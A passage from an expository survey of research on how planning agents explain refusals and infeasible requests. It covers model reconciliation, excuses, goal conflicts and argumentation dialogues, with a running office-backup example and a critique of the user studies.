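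These are the three facts in the MME rather than the two in the shorter MCE, because restoring a fact can only remove plans. The drawback is that the method assumes people's ignorance always makes a task look easier. It cannot represent the worker's belief that there is no licence (D3), which makes the task look harder, although the explanation it finds happens to work for the worker.

The agent doesn't need to know exactly which facts the person is missing, because an explanation that works for the simplest version of the task also works for every more detailed version. The person's version only has to lie somewhere in that range. A preprint of the same work, *Why Couldn't You do that?* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2019), compared explanations in five planning domains when the person's version was known and when it was unknown. Not knowing it made the explanation longer in only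 one domain, from 12 updates to 13 on average. In two domains it made the search faster, because the program was testing simpler versions of the task.

### When the user suggests a way

People often respond to a refusal with a suggestion. For example, the mission controller asks why the rover doesn't collect the rock from one named point and the soil from another. Sreedharan and colleagues turn such suggestions into constraints on the plan. Here, the plan must include both collecting actions, at any step and in either order.

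The general technique uses a finite-state machine, which reads the plan one action at a time and records how much of the advice the plan has followed. The program adds the machine's state to the planning task as extra facts, makes the actions update those facts, and adds to the goal that the machine must finish in an accepting state. A plan then solves the new task exactly when it solves the original task and follows the advice. If the new task is unsolvable, the program can explain why with the same three steps, hiding only facts that belong to the original task.

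When a request is feasible but the user's suggested method is not, the agent can refuse the method without refusing the request. If the request is also impossible, the suggestion shows which method the user has in mind, which can make the explanation much shorter. If the office worker says "then export it by hand", the agent only needs to answer that B3 is encrypted. It can leave out the copy service and the missing second copy, since neither affects a manual export. However, the worker may suggest the copy service next, which this answer doesn't address.

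In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people plans from three planning scenarios and collected 168 questions, of which 157 were "why" questions. People most often asked why the plan included a certain action (75 questions), followed by why it used one action and not another (35). Another 17 questions were about why the plan left an action out. Krarup and colleagues convert each kind of question into a constraint, plan again and show the user the new plan beside the original, so the user can see, for example, that their idea works but takes longer. If no plan satisfies the constraint, there is no new plan to show, and the agent has to explain the impossibility in some other way, such as by identifying an unreachable subgoal.

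### What people preferred and how long the search took

Sreedharan and colleagues ran two studies with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants read a conversation in which Bob presents a plan for moving a package and Alice asks for a different one, such as sending it by plane. Bob has to explain why her idea won't work, and participants chose the explanation they preferred. In the plane example, Bob tells her that the trucks have limited fuel, then adds one of several further explanations.

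The first study had 45 participants, of whom 39 passed a control question. They chose between an explanation that gave only the unreachable subgoal (the package can't get to the airport), one that added an example of a failed plan, and one that gave three failed plans with no subgoal. Nearly all of the 39 (94.8%) preferred an explanation that included the subgoal, and 51.28% chose the subgoal alone.

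The second study replaced the three failed plans with one and had 60 valid responses out of 75. An option with the subgoal was chosen by 75.4% of participants, and 44.2% wanted both the subgoal and the failed plan. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of people out of 60, so the paper contains a small error.

The second result is weaker than it looks because two of the three options included the subgoal, so people choosing at random would have picked one of them about 67% of the time. The first study's result is far above that level, but with 60 people, the second could easily be chance. The studies give good evidence that people dislike a list of failures, but little evidence that they prefer a subgoal to a single well-chosen example. The most popular option in the second study included both.

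Both studies measured preference, not understanding. Participants read about somebody else's problem and never had to use an explanation, for instance to predict whether another plan would fail for the same reason.

Sreedharan and colleagues also measured how long their program took on five problems in each of eight domains. It solved all 40 within the 100-minute limit. The table gives averages.

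| Domain | Facts the program could hide | Time (seconds) | Updates in the explanation | Updates to convey the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 4 | 8 | 11.6 | 30.2 |
| Satellite | 8 | 19 | 6 | 43.6 |
| Depots | 5 | 20 | 13 | 51 |
| Rover | 8 | 264 | 7.5 | 15.75 |
| Storage | 7 | 50 | 20 | 55.8 |
| Over-Rover | 8 | 2,047 | 29.8 | 92.6 |
| Over-TPP | 8 | 1,066 | 842.8 | 881.2 |
| Bottleneck | 3 | 504 | 60.8 | 66.2 |

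In the first five domains, the explanations contained between about one-seventh and one-half of the full model. But the researchers had made these tasks unsolvable by forbidding a subgoal that every plan needed, so there was always a clear subgoal to find. The method did less well on the last three domains, which come from a 2016 competition on detecting unsolvable tasks. It took between 8 and 34 minutes, and in two of the three domains its explanations contained almost the full model. One explanation had 843 updates, which is too many for a user to read. The method did produce a useful answer for one Over-Rover problem with eight goals, where it told the user about the rover's energy supply and identified two goals that the rover didn't have the energy to achieve.

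### Excuses

People who are told that a request is impossible often want to know what would make it possible. Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues (2010), in *Coming Up with Good Excuses*, call the answer an "excuse". They were working on a household robot whose sensors often missed objects, which left its planner with tasks it couldn't solve. Suppose the robot is in the living room and someone tells it to tidy the kitchen table, but the kitchen door is locked. Its excuse is that it could tidy the table if the door were unlocked.

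Formally, an excuse is a change to the initial state that makes the task solvable. It may add objects, such as a new key, but it may not remove any, and it may not alter facts that directly contribute to the goal. Otherwise the robot could say that it would succeed if the table were already tidy. Göbelbecker and colleagues then rank excuses:

- An acceptable excuse contains no unnecessary changes. If moving one key would be enough, the excuse doesn't move two.
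- A good excuse doesn't stop at a fact that the agent could bring about itself after some other change. "If the door were unlocked" is a poor excuse if the robot could unlock the door with a key that is out of reach. The better excuse is that the key would have to be in the room.
- A perfect excuse is the cheapest good one, given a cost for each kind of change.

Sometimes two excuses explain each other. A robot may need a key to open a door but have to go through that door to get the key. Göbelbecker and colleagues compare this to the children's song "There's a Hole in the Bucket" and count both the locked door and the missing key as good excuses.

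By these definitions, "if there were a second copy" is an acceptable excuse for not deleting B3, but not a good one, because the agent could make the copy itself if the service were running or the file were unencrypted. Those two changes are the good excuses, and either would let the agent meet the request. Which one is perfect depends on the cost assigned to each change. Restarting a service is probably a smaller change than decrypting a confidential file. The licence doesn't appear in either excuse because it is already in place.

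Each of these excuses is a single change, whereas the MME needed three updates. An explanation usually needs more changes because it has to rule out every plan the person might think of, while an excuse only has to make one plan work.

To find an excuse, the program adds special actions that change facts. It can use them only before the main plan begins, and each carries such a large penalty that the plan with the lowest total penalty uses as few as possible. An ordinary planner then finds the excuse and the plan together. Göbelbecker and colleagues prove that deciding whether an excuse exists is as hard as planning if the number of new objects is limited. With no limit, the problem is undecidable in one common planning formalism. The team tested the method by deleting facts and objects from standard tasks. In two domains, a fast search found an excuse within ten seconds in all but one of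 44 cases. It was much slower in a third domain, where it failed on the two largest tasks. A search that guaranteed the excuse with the lowest penalty often ran out of time.

Sreedharan and colleagues object that in a complex task, an excuse may not be enough to show why the request failed. A worker told to "start the copy service" knows what to do, but not that the deletion was waiting for a second copy. Naming the unreachable subgoal shows the worker what is missing but not how to supply it. An agent could easily give both in one sentence. An excuse also implies that the agent will comply once the service is running, so the worker can test whether the stated reason was the real one.

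The best remedy may be to change the actions available to the agent rather than the initial state. For example, the office could give the agent permission to restart the copy service, which would add an action to its model. Göbelbecker and colleagues leave out changes to actions because there are far too many possibilities. Other researchers have since developed ways to alter or remove actions. Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso (2026) survey this work in *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* and find that none of it creates new actions from scratch. They also find very few systems that can consider two kinds of change together, and no systematic way to compare, say, a new action with a more modest goal.

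Excuses are riskier when the refusal is a "must not", because they may show people how to get around the rule if the agent can't check the facts for itself. For example, the robot that walked off the edge once someone had promised to catch it could have given the excuse that somebody would have to be there to catch it. A user who hears this knows to promise to catch the robot, whether or not they mean to do it.

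### Goals that conflict

Göbelbecker and colleagues don't allow an excuse to drop a goal, because ignoring part of a request doesn't explain anything. But a long request may include wishes that matter less than others, and the person may be happy to give some of them up. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, use two kinds of goal sets to explain such cases. For a set of goals G:

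- A minimal unsolvable subset, or minimal conflict, is a set C ⊆ G that no plan can achieve in full, although some plan achieves any smaller part of it.
- A minimal correction set is a set R ⊆ G such that some plan achieves everything in G except R, but dropping only part of R would not be enough.

In one example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but the cooking and the match are both in the evening. The minimal conflict is {cooking, match}, and there are two minimal correction sets, {cooking} and {match}. Shopping appears in none of these sets because it doesn't cause the problem. If the match also clashed with a haircut, the parent could drop either the match or both the cooking and the haircut. Every correction set must include at least one goal from each conflict, so a program can compute all the correction sets from the conflicts.

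The conflicts explain why a request is impossible, and the correction sets show how to make it possible. The number of conflicts and correction sets can grow exponentially with the number of goals, so a full answer may be far too long to read. Fouilhé and colleagues use a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to suggest questions, translate the user's own questions into formal queries and put the results into words. A conventional planner computes the plans, conflicts and corrections, so the language model does not determine what is feasible.

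In a test of the system, 131 people had to plan a family's afternoon. They could choose from 19 goals, each worth points, and had 15 minutes to find a feasible combination with as many points as possible. The goals had 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal correction sets. One group could talk to the language model, while the other chose questions from a fixed list and received template answers.

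Participants who used the language model averaged 20.8 points out of a possible 27, compared with 20.5 for the template group, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, they rated their explanations as significantly more helpful than the template group did. People who asked the language model more questions tended to score higher, while the template group showed no such pattern, but this could be because more motivated people both asked more and planned better. The study had no group without explanations because earlier research had found that explaining goal conflicts was better than giving no explanation.

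Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 of the users' questions by hand and found that the model had interpreted 91 correctly. Most of its mistakes led only to a request for clarification. They did not measure whether its summaries of the conflicts were accurate, which matters more for honesty. There can be up to 224 conflicts, so the model has to select which to mention. The system does not check its answer against the planner's results before the user reads it.

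## Unknown beliefs, disputed facts and disputed values

In the backup example, the agent knew exactly which four facts the worker had wrong. A real agent would rarely know that much, and watching the worker would be of limited help because, as Sreedharan and colleagues point out, people's past behaviour reveals their own view of a task, whereas an explanation has to correct what they think the agent's model is.

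Sometimes a system has nobody to watch or ask. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) covers reports written for whoever takes over a task next. The system must write the report before anyone knows who that will be, so it can't model the reader. Instead, it tries to establish the state of the task and records where each piece of information came from. An agent that refuses a request overnight and leaves a note for the morning shift is in much the same position.

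### One explanation for every possible listener

*Handling Model Uncertainty and Multiplicity in Explanations via Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati) represents the agent's uncertainty by marking some entries in the person's model as merely possible. With k such entries, there are 2ᵏ candidate models. In the paper's main example, a rescue robot explains its route to a commander outside a damaged building. The robot doesn't know what she believes about two of the paths, whether she thinks it can use its hands, or whether she knows that it needs them to clear rubble. These four unknowns give 16 candidate models.

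The robot looks for a "conformant" explanation, a single set of updates that makes its plan optimal in all 16 candidate models. To avoid testing each one, it builds the most permissive and the strictest models its uncertainty allows. A better plan that works in any candidate would also work in the permissive model, and a plan that works in the strict model works in every candidate. The explanation therefore succeeds for all the candidates if, after the updates, the robot's plan is optimal in the permissive model and still works in the strict one. In a test with 16 candidates, this search took 292 seconds, compared with 936 for finding a separate explanation for each candidate.

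A refusal needs only the permissive model, because there is no plan to carry out in the strict one. If the agent is unsure what the person believes about all four facts in the backup example, the permissive model has a second copy, a running copy service, an export licence and an unencrypted file. To block every route, the agent must give D1 (there is no second copy), D2 (the service is down) and D4 (the file is encrypted). These three facts are also the MME, the smallest explanation that no later discovery can undo. The two definitions coincide whenever the agent is unsure about every difference between the models, because an explanation that works whatever the person already knows also works whatever they find out later.

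A conformant explanation often tells people things they already know. For example, one of the three updates in the rescue robot's explanation is that the robot needs its hands to clear rubble, which the commander already knew. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that such redundancy can be annoying and may reduce trust.

An agent can give a shorter explanation if it accepts a small risk that the explanation will fail. If it has a probability for each uncertain entry, it can calculate an explanation's "robustness", the total probability of the candidate models in which the explanation works. A conformant explanation has a robustness of 1. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the worker knows about the licence and, independently, a 20% chance that they think B3 is unencrypted. Once the worker has heard D1 and D2, they will see a way to delete B3 only if they know about the licence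 and also think B3 is unencrypted, which has a probability of 10%. The shorter explanation therefore has a robustness of 0.9, and the agent can add D4 if the worker brings up the export.

The same method works for several listeners at once. The agent treats beliefs they all share as certain and beliefs only some of them hold as possible. It can then give them all one explanation, although some of the updates will be new to only one or two people.

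### Asking before explaining

The agent could also ask the worker, "Did you know B3 has only one copy?" If the worker says yes, the agent can leave out D1 and give only D2 and D4, two updates instead of three. If the worker says no, the agent hasn't saved anything, although the question has already revealed most of D1. A neutral question, such as how many copies the worker thinks there are, would reveal less.

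Other questions can shorten the explanation in a less attractive way. If the agent asks about the licence and the worker says there isn't one, D1 and D2 are enough, but only because the agent doesn't correct a mistake it now knows about. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that this can amount to lying by omission.

They call a plan for what to ask and what to tell a "conditional explanation". Their program searches a tree in which each question has one branch per answer. An ordinary search would give full weight to both branches and could reject a question that usually saves time because one of its answers leads to a long explanation. They therefore count the longer branch at a discount:

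cost of a question's branches = cost of the shorter branch + γ × cost of the longer branch,

where γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, the search considers only the lucky answer.

In their tests on 15 planning problems, with γ = 0.4, the conditional explanation was one update shorter than the conformant one in seven problems. In two of those seven, the program asked no questions, so asking can't explain the difference. In the other five, it asked ten questions in total and saved five updates. An easy question may still be worth asking if it spares the person a technical correction, but these results don't suggest that asking makes conversations much shorter. The answers came from a simulated person who always knew exactly what they believed.

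If the agent has no estimate of the listener's beliefs, it can learn from other people. Sreedharan and colleagues describe showing a group various plans, along with facts about the robot, and recording which steps made sense to them. A program learns to predict these judgements, then looks for the set of facts that takes the least effort to communicate and should make every step of a new plan understandable. A refusal has no steps to judge, but people could say whether the refusal itself made sense. The method relies on the new listener having roughly the same beliefs as the group, which is plausible for employees in one office but less so for the general public.

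### Working out the gap from what the person says

People reveal some of their beliefs when they ask for an explanation. Someone who asks why a robot can't do something presumably thinks it should be able to. Besch and colleagues built a wheelchair-mounted arm that uses this evidence instead of storing a model of the user. A language model matches the words of the question to entries in the robot's own models.

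Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 recorded situations, running each three times. It was always right when the problem was an object the robot hadn't detected. It scored 78.79% when the problem was an unmet precondition, and 78.12% when it had to suggest a remedy, such as moving the wheelchair for a better view. Many of the mistakes about preconditions came from odd names. For example, the robot's database listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes misread as an IKEA bag. Adding a glossary of such terms raised the precondition score to 92.42%.

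The same language model did considerably worse on all three tasks when it had only the camera image and a general description of the robot. This is to be expected, since the explanation depends on what the robot believes about the scene, which a picture doesn't show. The model had only 24 billion parameters, so a larger one might well need less help with names.

The test had no users. One of the researchers and the language model itself graded the answers against the explanations that the team expected. Their grades agreed closely but don't show whether an answer would have cleared up a real person's confusion. The method also suits a robot that considers one action at a time. If the worker asked such a system why it can't delete B3, it would find the unmet precondition and answer that there is no second copy. The worker would have to ask again to learn about the copy service.

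*On Model Reconciliation* (Dung and Son, 2022) makes this kind of follow-up part of the method. The robot presents its plan, and the person can accept it, point out that they already knew something the robot told them, explain why they think the plan would fail, or offer a shorter plan. In one example, block *a* is on block *b*, and the robot has to put *b* on *a*. The person thinks this takes a single step. The robot answers that it has to be holding *b* first. The person then suggests picking up *b* and stacking it, and the robot answers that it can't pick up *b* while something is on top of it. The person then accepts the robot's four-step plan.

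This would work well for refusals. The worker says "just delete it", and the agent gives D1. The worker says "then have the copy service make a copy", and the agent gives D2. The worker has no further ideas and accepts the refusal. The agent has found the minimally complete explanation, {D1, D2}, without knowing the worker's beliefs in advance, because the worker's suggestions took the place of the planner's counterexamples in the search. A later discovery can still undo this explanation, but that matters less here. If the worker hears about the licence, they can come back and suggest an export, and the agent can then tell them about the encryption.

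But agreement doesn't show that the two models match. In the blocks example, the person still has a false belief about how the robot takes one block off another, and the robot has no way to detect this. Dung and Son also assume that both sides are truthful, that communication is perfect and that the person's model is an approximation of the robot's. In their tests, a second program played the person. The two programs agreed after one to seven rounds, but one conversation took over an hour, nearly all of it spent planning.

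An agent can also treat each reply as evidence about the person's other beliefs. In *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2025), the agent starts by giving every possible combination of beliefs the same probability. When either side makes an argument, the agent estimates the probability p that the person believes it. It then divides p among the combinations that fit the argument and 1 − p among the rest, in proportion to their earlier probabilities. In one example, two of the eight combinations fit the argument. With p = 0.67, the probability of each of those two rises from 0.125 to about 0.335, and that of each of the others falls to about 0.055.

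People tend to overrate small probabilities and underrate large ones, so the system fits a curve to each person to convert their stated confidence into a probability. Tang and colleagues tested it on conversations in which 184 people debated with an AI assistant whether a venue would suit a company event, and found that it outperformed earlier methods for argument-based dialogue. However, it estimates how far people themselves believe the arguments about the venue, whereas the methods above estimate what people think the agent believes. A worker who says "the copy service is running" may be reporting either kind of belief.

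### Explaining through argument

Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, let the person argue back. The agent has a set of statements, KB_R, and the person has a set, KB_E, which contains what they think the agent believes and may be empty. As in the logic-based version of model reconciliation, the aim is for the agent's decision to follow from the person's set as well. Neither side can see the other's statements, but both can see everything said so far. There are four moves:

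- Query: the person asks why the agent believes something. After the opening question, they can ask only about premises that the agent has used.
- Support: the agent answers a query with an argument, a minimal set of its own statements from which the claim follows.
- Refute: either side gives an argument that contradicts something the other has said. The argument can borrow the other side's statements.
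- Understand: a side with nothing left to ask, support or refute acknowledges what the other has said. The dialogue ends when the person makes this move.

In the paper's example, the agent believes *a*, *b*, *d* and *f*. It also believes that *a* and *b* together imply *c*, that *d* rules out *e*, and that *f* implies *d*. The person thinks that the agent believes *e* and *g*, that *e* rules out *c*, and that *g* and *a* together rule out *f*.

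The person asks why *c* is true, and the agent answers that it follows from *a* and *b*. The person objects that *e* rules out *c*. The agent replies that *d* rules out *e*. The person asks why *d* is true, and the agent answers that it follows from *f*. The person then objects that *g* and *a* rule out *f*, using *a* from the agent's first answer. The agent has no argument against this, so it makes the "understand" move, and the person does the same.

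Vasileiou and colleagues measure understanding by how similar the two sets of statements are after the person has added the agent's arguments to their own set. The measure is the average of two fractions, one for the statements themselves and one for the simple facts that follow from them. Each fraction is twice the number of shared items divided by the total number in both sets. Here, that gives

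½ × 14/16 + ½ × 12/13 ≈ 0.90.

A single-shot explanation would give the person *a*, *b* and the rule that they imply *c*, and would retract *e*. Vasileiou and colleagues report a similarity of 0.50 for this explanation, but their formula gives about 0.56 because the person can now also infer that *e* is false.

The dialogue scores higher either way, but the measure is biased towards it. The dialogue gave the person seven statements and the single-shot explanation gave three, although both were enough to make *c* follow. An explanation that listed everything the agent believes and retracted everything else would score a perfect 1. The measure shows how much of the agent's model the person has absorbed rather than how well they understand one decision, and it gives higher scores to the long explanations that minimal explanations are meant to avoid.

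The same problem affects the computational results. Vasileiou and colleagues ran dialogues between two programs with sets of 200 to 800,000 statements and four levels of conflict. Dialogue increased similarity more than a single-shot explanation in 62 of 64 conditions. With the largest sets and the most conflict, it raised similarity by 67.6 percentage points, compared with 37.8 for the single-shot explanation, but it took 556 moves, which is too many for a person. With the smallest sets, the dialogues took 9 to 21 moves, and the advantage was at most 2.5 points.

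They also ran a study with 97 people, who had to find out why a household robot called Roomie was offline. Of these, 49 read a single-shot explanation, while the other 48 could choose from four prepared questions and stop whenever they liked.

| | Single-shot | Dialogue | Dialogue, one question | Dialogue, several questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 49 | 48 | 11 | 37 |
| Comprehension (out of 4) | 0.30 | 2.60 | 1.18 | 3.02 |
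| Satisfaction (out of 5) | 2.94 | 3.57 | 3.09 | 3.74 |

The gap in comprehension is very large, but the single-shot group's score is suspiciously low. The test had four questions with four options each, so people guessing at random would have averaged 1. The group's average of 0.30 suggests the explanation left out the facts the test asked about, and the introduction made some wrong answers look right. For example, the correct answer to one question was that the app was out of date, but the introduction had told participants that the app showed Roomie as connected. The study may therefore show mainly that people do better when they have more of the relevant facts. A third group that read the same facts in a list would have shown whether the arguing itself helps.

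People in the dialogue group also chose how many questions to ask. Those who asked several may have scored higher because they were already more interested in the problem.

### Understanding without agreement

Vasileiou and colleagues prove that every dialogue ends, because both sides have a finite number of statements and can't repeat themselves. They also prove that every finished dialogue succeeds, which is surprising because the agent in the example never answered the last objection.

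The proof starts from the fact that the agent's decision follows from the agent's own statements, so the agent always has an argument for it. Once the agent has given that argument, the person adds its premises to their set. If the result is contradictory, they remove some of their own earlier statements, never the agent's. The decision must then follow from what is left, which is how Vasileiou and colleagues define success. In the example, the person drops the rule that *g* and *a* rule out *f* because it conflicts with what the agent said, even though nobody has refuted it.

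This makes sense because KB_E is only the person's picture of the agent. Vasileiou and colleagues explain in a footnote that people therefore "have no qualms adopting information" from the agent. If the agent says it believes the copy service is down, the worker can safely record that the agent believes this, whatever they think about the service themselves. It would be absurd for people to form their own opinions this way, because an agent could win any argument by stating its premises.

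The theorem is about understanding, and it doesn't show that the agent is right. Even its conclusion about understanding is partly assumed, because the theorem treats people as absorbing every argument perfectly and seeing everything that follows from it. An agent can also make itself completely understood and still fail to convince the person. Vasileiou and colleagues compare their dialogue with a persuasion dialogue that starts from the same statements and ends with the agent failing to convince the person of *c*.

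The theory is less clear about what an objection means. Formally, "but the service is running" can only mean "I thought you believed that the service was running", so the agent fully answers it by saying that it doesn't believe this. Most people who say it will mean that the service really is running and the agent is mistaken. An agent that treats these factual objections as remarks about its beliefs will respond to every challenge by restating those beliefs.

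### Facts, rules, values and reasoning

Someone who understands a refusal may still disagree with it because they dispute a fact, a rule, a value or a step in the reasoning. Model reconciliation can identify any of these disagreements but resolve only some of them.

A dispute about facts is the easiest to settle. If the worker and the agent disagree about whether the copy service is running, someone can check. Model reconciliation helps by narrowing the dispute from "you should be able to delete this" to a claim that people can check against a log. The worker learns from D2 only what the agent believes, and still needs evidence that it is true.

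A dispute about a rule may be about a fact. If the worker thinks the second-copy rule covers only client files, the policy's text may settle the question. If the text is ambiguous, someone with authority has to interpret it. If the worker accepts that the rule applies but thinks it is a bad rule, they need to raise the objection with whoever can change it.

Disputes about values are harder because neither side has to be mistaken. Suppose office rules allow the agent to delete B3 without a second copy, but the agent advises waiting a day until it can make one. Both sides think there is a 2% chance that someone will need the file, and both rate a day's delay as a harm of 5. The agent rates losing a file that someone needs as a harm of 500, and the worker rates it as 100. For the agent, deleting the file now has an expected harm of 0.02 × 500 = 10, which is more than the harm of the delay, so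 waiting is better. For the worker, the expected harm is 0.02 × 100 = 2, so deleting it now is better.

The 2017 definition of an explanation allows updates about costs, so the agent can tell the worker that it uses a cost of 500. Its advice is then optimal in the worker's model of the agent, which makes the explanation complete. The worker still wants to delete the file, but now knows that arguing about the 2% is pointless. If the decision belongs to the worker, the agent can adopt their figure and delete the file. If it belongs to the organisation, the worker knows to challenge the 500.

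Research on model reconciliation has mostly not addressed this problem. Chakraborti and colleagues noted in *Human-Aware Planning Revisited* that they had not yet considered differences in cost, and suggested that an agent might learn people's costs through interaction. Besch and colleagues leave conflicting goals to future work. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lets a person and a robot tell each other their preferences, but assumes that some way of doing the task will satisfy both. That is reasonable in the proposed test, where the two prepare a dinner party and the robot can cook what the person likes. It doesn't hold for the worker and the agent, who can't both have their way about B3.

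Finally, two sides can agree on every premise and still reach different conclusions because one of them has reasoned badly. If the person can't follow the agent's reasoning, the agent can simplify the problem or, as Sreedharan and colleagues suggest, work through an example, such as a plan that includes the step the person wanted but costs more. Dialogue helps here too, because each "why?" breaks a long argument into shorter ones. But researchers can't yet predict how much effort a given explanation will require, and Sreedharan and colleagues say they are "still far" from modelling people's reasoning accurately.

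The agent may also have reasoned badly. Its planner may have a bug or may have stopped searching too soon, and the worker may see a route that it missed. More updates won't help, because the agent's model already contains everything it needs. The agent should test the worker's suggestion in its own model, or produce a certificate that no plan exists.

It isn't always obvious which kind of disagreement two parties are having. Moorman and colleagues have the person restate what the robot has told them, which shows that they heard it. It would be better to ask the worker what the agent would do if the copy service came back. If the worker says it would make a copy and then delete B3, they understand the refusal, and any remaining disagreement must have another source.

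### When the person is right

Suppose the worker replies, "Someone restarted the copy service at noon." The agent last checked at nine, so D2 is out of date. The refusal was honest, since it followed from what the agent believed, but it was wrong. The agent could use the service to copy B3 and then delete the original.

Dialectical reconciliation handles this badly. The worker has refuted D2, and the agent has no counterargument, so the agent makes the "understand" move. The worker has nothing to add, and the dialogue ends. By the theorem, the dialogue has succeeded because the worker knows why the agent refused. But the theory updates only the worker's statements, so the agent still believes the service is down and still won't delete the file.

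Moorman and colleagues allow for either the robot or the person to be missing a fact. When the two disagree, a language model decides which one is missing it, and the robot either updates its own model or explains the fact to the person. But so far the researchers have dealt only with cases where both sides' beliefs are true but incomplete. They define the truth as the combined knowledge of both sides. In the backup example, that definition would make the copy service both running and down.

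The wheelchair-mounted arm does let users overwrite its mistaken entries, but it sometimes checks first. If the user insists that a mug is there, the system looks for it in the camera image and may suggest a better viewing position. If that fails, it adds the mug anyway and asks the user to steer the arm towards it. Users can correct only the robot's model of the current scene. Teaching it a new skill or a new kind of object usually takes an expert.

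Taking the user's word is sensible when the user can see the mug and the robot can't. For an office agent, it depends on which fact is in dispute. If the agent accepts the worker's claim that the copy service is running, it will try to make a copy before it deletes anything. If the worker is wrong, the copy fails and B3 is safe. But if the worker disputes D1 and says there is a second copy on an old server, an agent that accepts this will delete the file right away, and the file will be lost if the worker is wrong. The agent should look for the copy on the server first.

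The agent can also make its mistakes easier to spot by saying what it observed and when. A bare refusal doesn't include a claim that a worker could correct. "The copy service was down when I checked at nine" is barely longer than "the copy service is down", and it lets a worker who knows about the restart see right away why the agent is wrong.

A short explanation can leave an error in M^R uncorrected. The search for the smallest explanation ignores this risk because it assumes that M^R is correct, so it treats every update that the refusal doesn't need as a waste of the listener's time. Suppose the copy service is still down, but someone decrypted B3 this morning, so a manual export would now work. The agent knows about the licence but thinks the file is still encrypted, while the worker knows the file isn't encrypted but thinks there is no licence. If the agent explains its refusal with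 only D1 and D2, neither has any reason to mention what they know, and the worker accepts a refusal that no longer has any basis.

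## How people respond to explained plans and explained refusals

Research on explanations measures at least four things. In the backup example, these are how happy the worker is with the agent's reply (satisfaction), how far they believe it (perceived accuracy), whether they know why the agent refused (understanding), and what they do next, such as restarting the service or deleting B3 by hand (later decisions). Someone can accept a refusal without understanding it. Model reconciliation aims at understanding, and may do little for satisfaction because the worker still doesn't get what they asked for.

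Most studies of refusals measure satisfaction. The main test of model reconciliation itself measured people's decisions, but it dealt with plans.

### People in the robot's place

In 2019, Chakraborti and colleagues published what they believed was the first evaluation of these explanations with people, using a mock search and rescue mission. A robot works inside a damaged building while a human commander outside follows its progress on a map drawn before the disaster. Rubble has closed some paths and others have opened, so the robot's best route may look wasteful or impossible on the commander's map. The robot's and commander's models differed only in their maps, which made the differences easy for non-experts to see.

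In the first experiment, students played the robot. They saw the correct map with a route marked on it, next to a teammate's outdated map. They had to annotate the outdated map to show the teammate that the route worked and that no better one existed. The researchers excluded five students who misread the instructions, leaving 22, each with 12 routes to explain. Twelve students had only these instructions, and the other ten also had to use as little information as possible.

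The first group mostly produced model patches, marking every difference between the maps, even those that didn't affect the route. The second group mostly produced minimally complete explanations (MCEs). Plan patches, which show that a route works but not necessarily that it is the best, were rare.

Chakraborti and colleagues had expected people to leave out irrelevant details without being asked, so the first group's behaviour surprised them. They suggest it happened because the maps had few differences and nobody was short of time. A full list also saves the explainer from working out which differences matter, and later discoveries can't invalidate it, as they can an MCE.

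The preference for complete explanations is less informative than it looks, because the instructions asked for them. People had to show that the route was the best, which a plan patch often can't do. The researchers had also shown participants how to annotate a map, so the experiment can't show whether people would explain a plan by correcting beliefs on their own. Most participants agreed that map changes were necessary to explain their routes, but they were less sure that the changes were sufficient, and many added written notes. Some notes compared the route with specific alternatives the teammate might have in mind, and others gave each route's cost.

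These were also the choices of people giving explanations. Someone who likes to list everything may not enjoy reading such a list.

### People in the commander's place

In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander. They saw 12 routes on a map that might be out of date and had to decide whether each was the best route or just a workable one. They could also pass or ask for an explanation, shown as changes to their map. They gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for each explanation, with cash bonuses for high scores. People who asked about the robot's best route received a randomly chosen type of explanation, either a model patch, a plan patch or an MCE.

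A large majority of those who asked for an explanation reached the conclusion it supported. After a model patch or an MCE, they judged the robot's route to be the best. On four or five of the maps (the paper gives both numbers), the plan patch made another route look better, and people judged the robot's route to be workable but not the best. Chakraborti and colleagues count this judgment as correct because it follows from the updated map. But the robot's route was the best, so true updates had led people to a false conclusion.

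This is good evidence that completeness matters to listeners. It also suggests that an MCE is enough for a correct decision, even though people seldom give one unprompted. The experiment didn't test minimally monotonic explanations, because each map was a separate problem.

The accuracy figures cover only people who asked for an explanation, and no group judged the same routes without one. Most participants said the explanations were helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. Without a comparison group, that growth could simply be the result of participants getting used to the game.

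The theory was less successful at predicting when people would want an explanation. It implies that people should ask for one when the robot's plan isn't the best in their own model, but about 40% of the time they didn't. The 5-point penalty for asking is unlikely to be the reason. If an explanation settles the question, asking is worth 50 − 5 = 45 points. A guess with probability p of being right is worth 50p − 20(1 − p) points on average, which exceeds 45 only if p is above about 93%. Chakraborti and colleagues think the most likely cause is the limits of human reasoning. People may not have noticed the better route on their own map.

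Participants also asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the route was already the best on their map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to the game, which rewarded caution, and to the effort of checking a route. Participants also knew that their map might be wrong, so they may have asked because they were unsure even about a route that looked best on it. The basic theory does not account for this doubt, because it treats the person as simply believing M^H.

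A 2018 preprint by Chakraborti and colleagues contains some figures that the published version leaves out. The robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 updates to explain. Plans that matched the commander's expectations needed no explanation but cost 16, and compromise plans cost 8.5 and needed one update. Participants also seemed to fall into two groups, one that asked for explanations often and one that seldom did. The preprint's counts are puzzling because they total 447 (382 cases that needed an explanation, 25 with compromise plans and 40 with expected plans), whereas 27 people judging 12 maps each would produce only 324.

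Even so, the 40% figure suggests a risk for agents that explain a refusal only on request, because a person who doesn't ask may have misjudged the situation without knowing it.

### Brief and informative refusals

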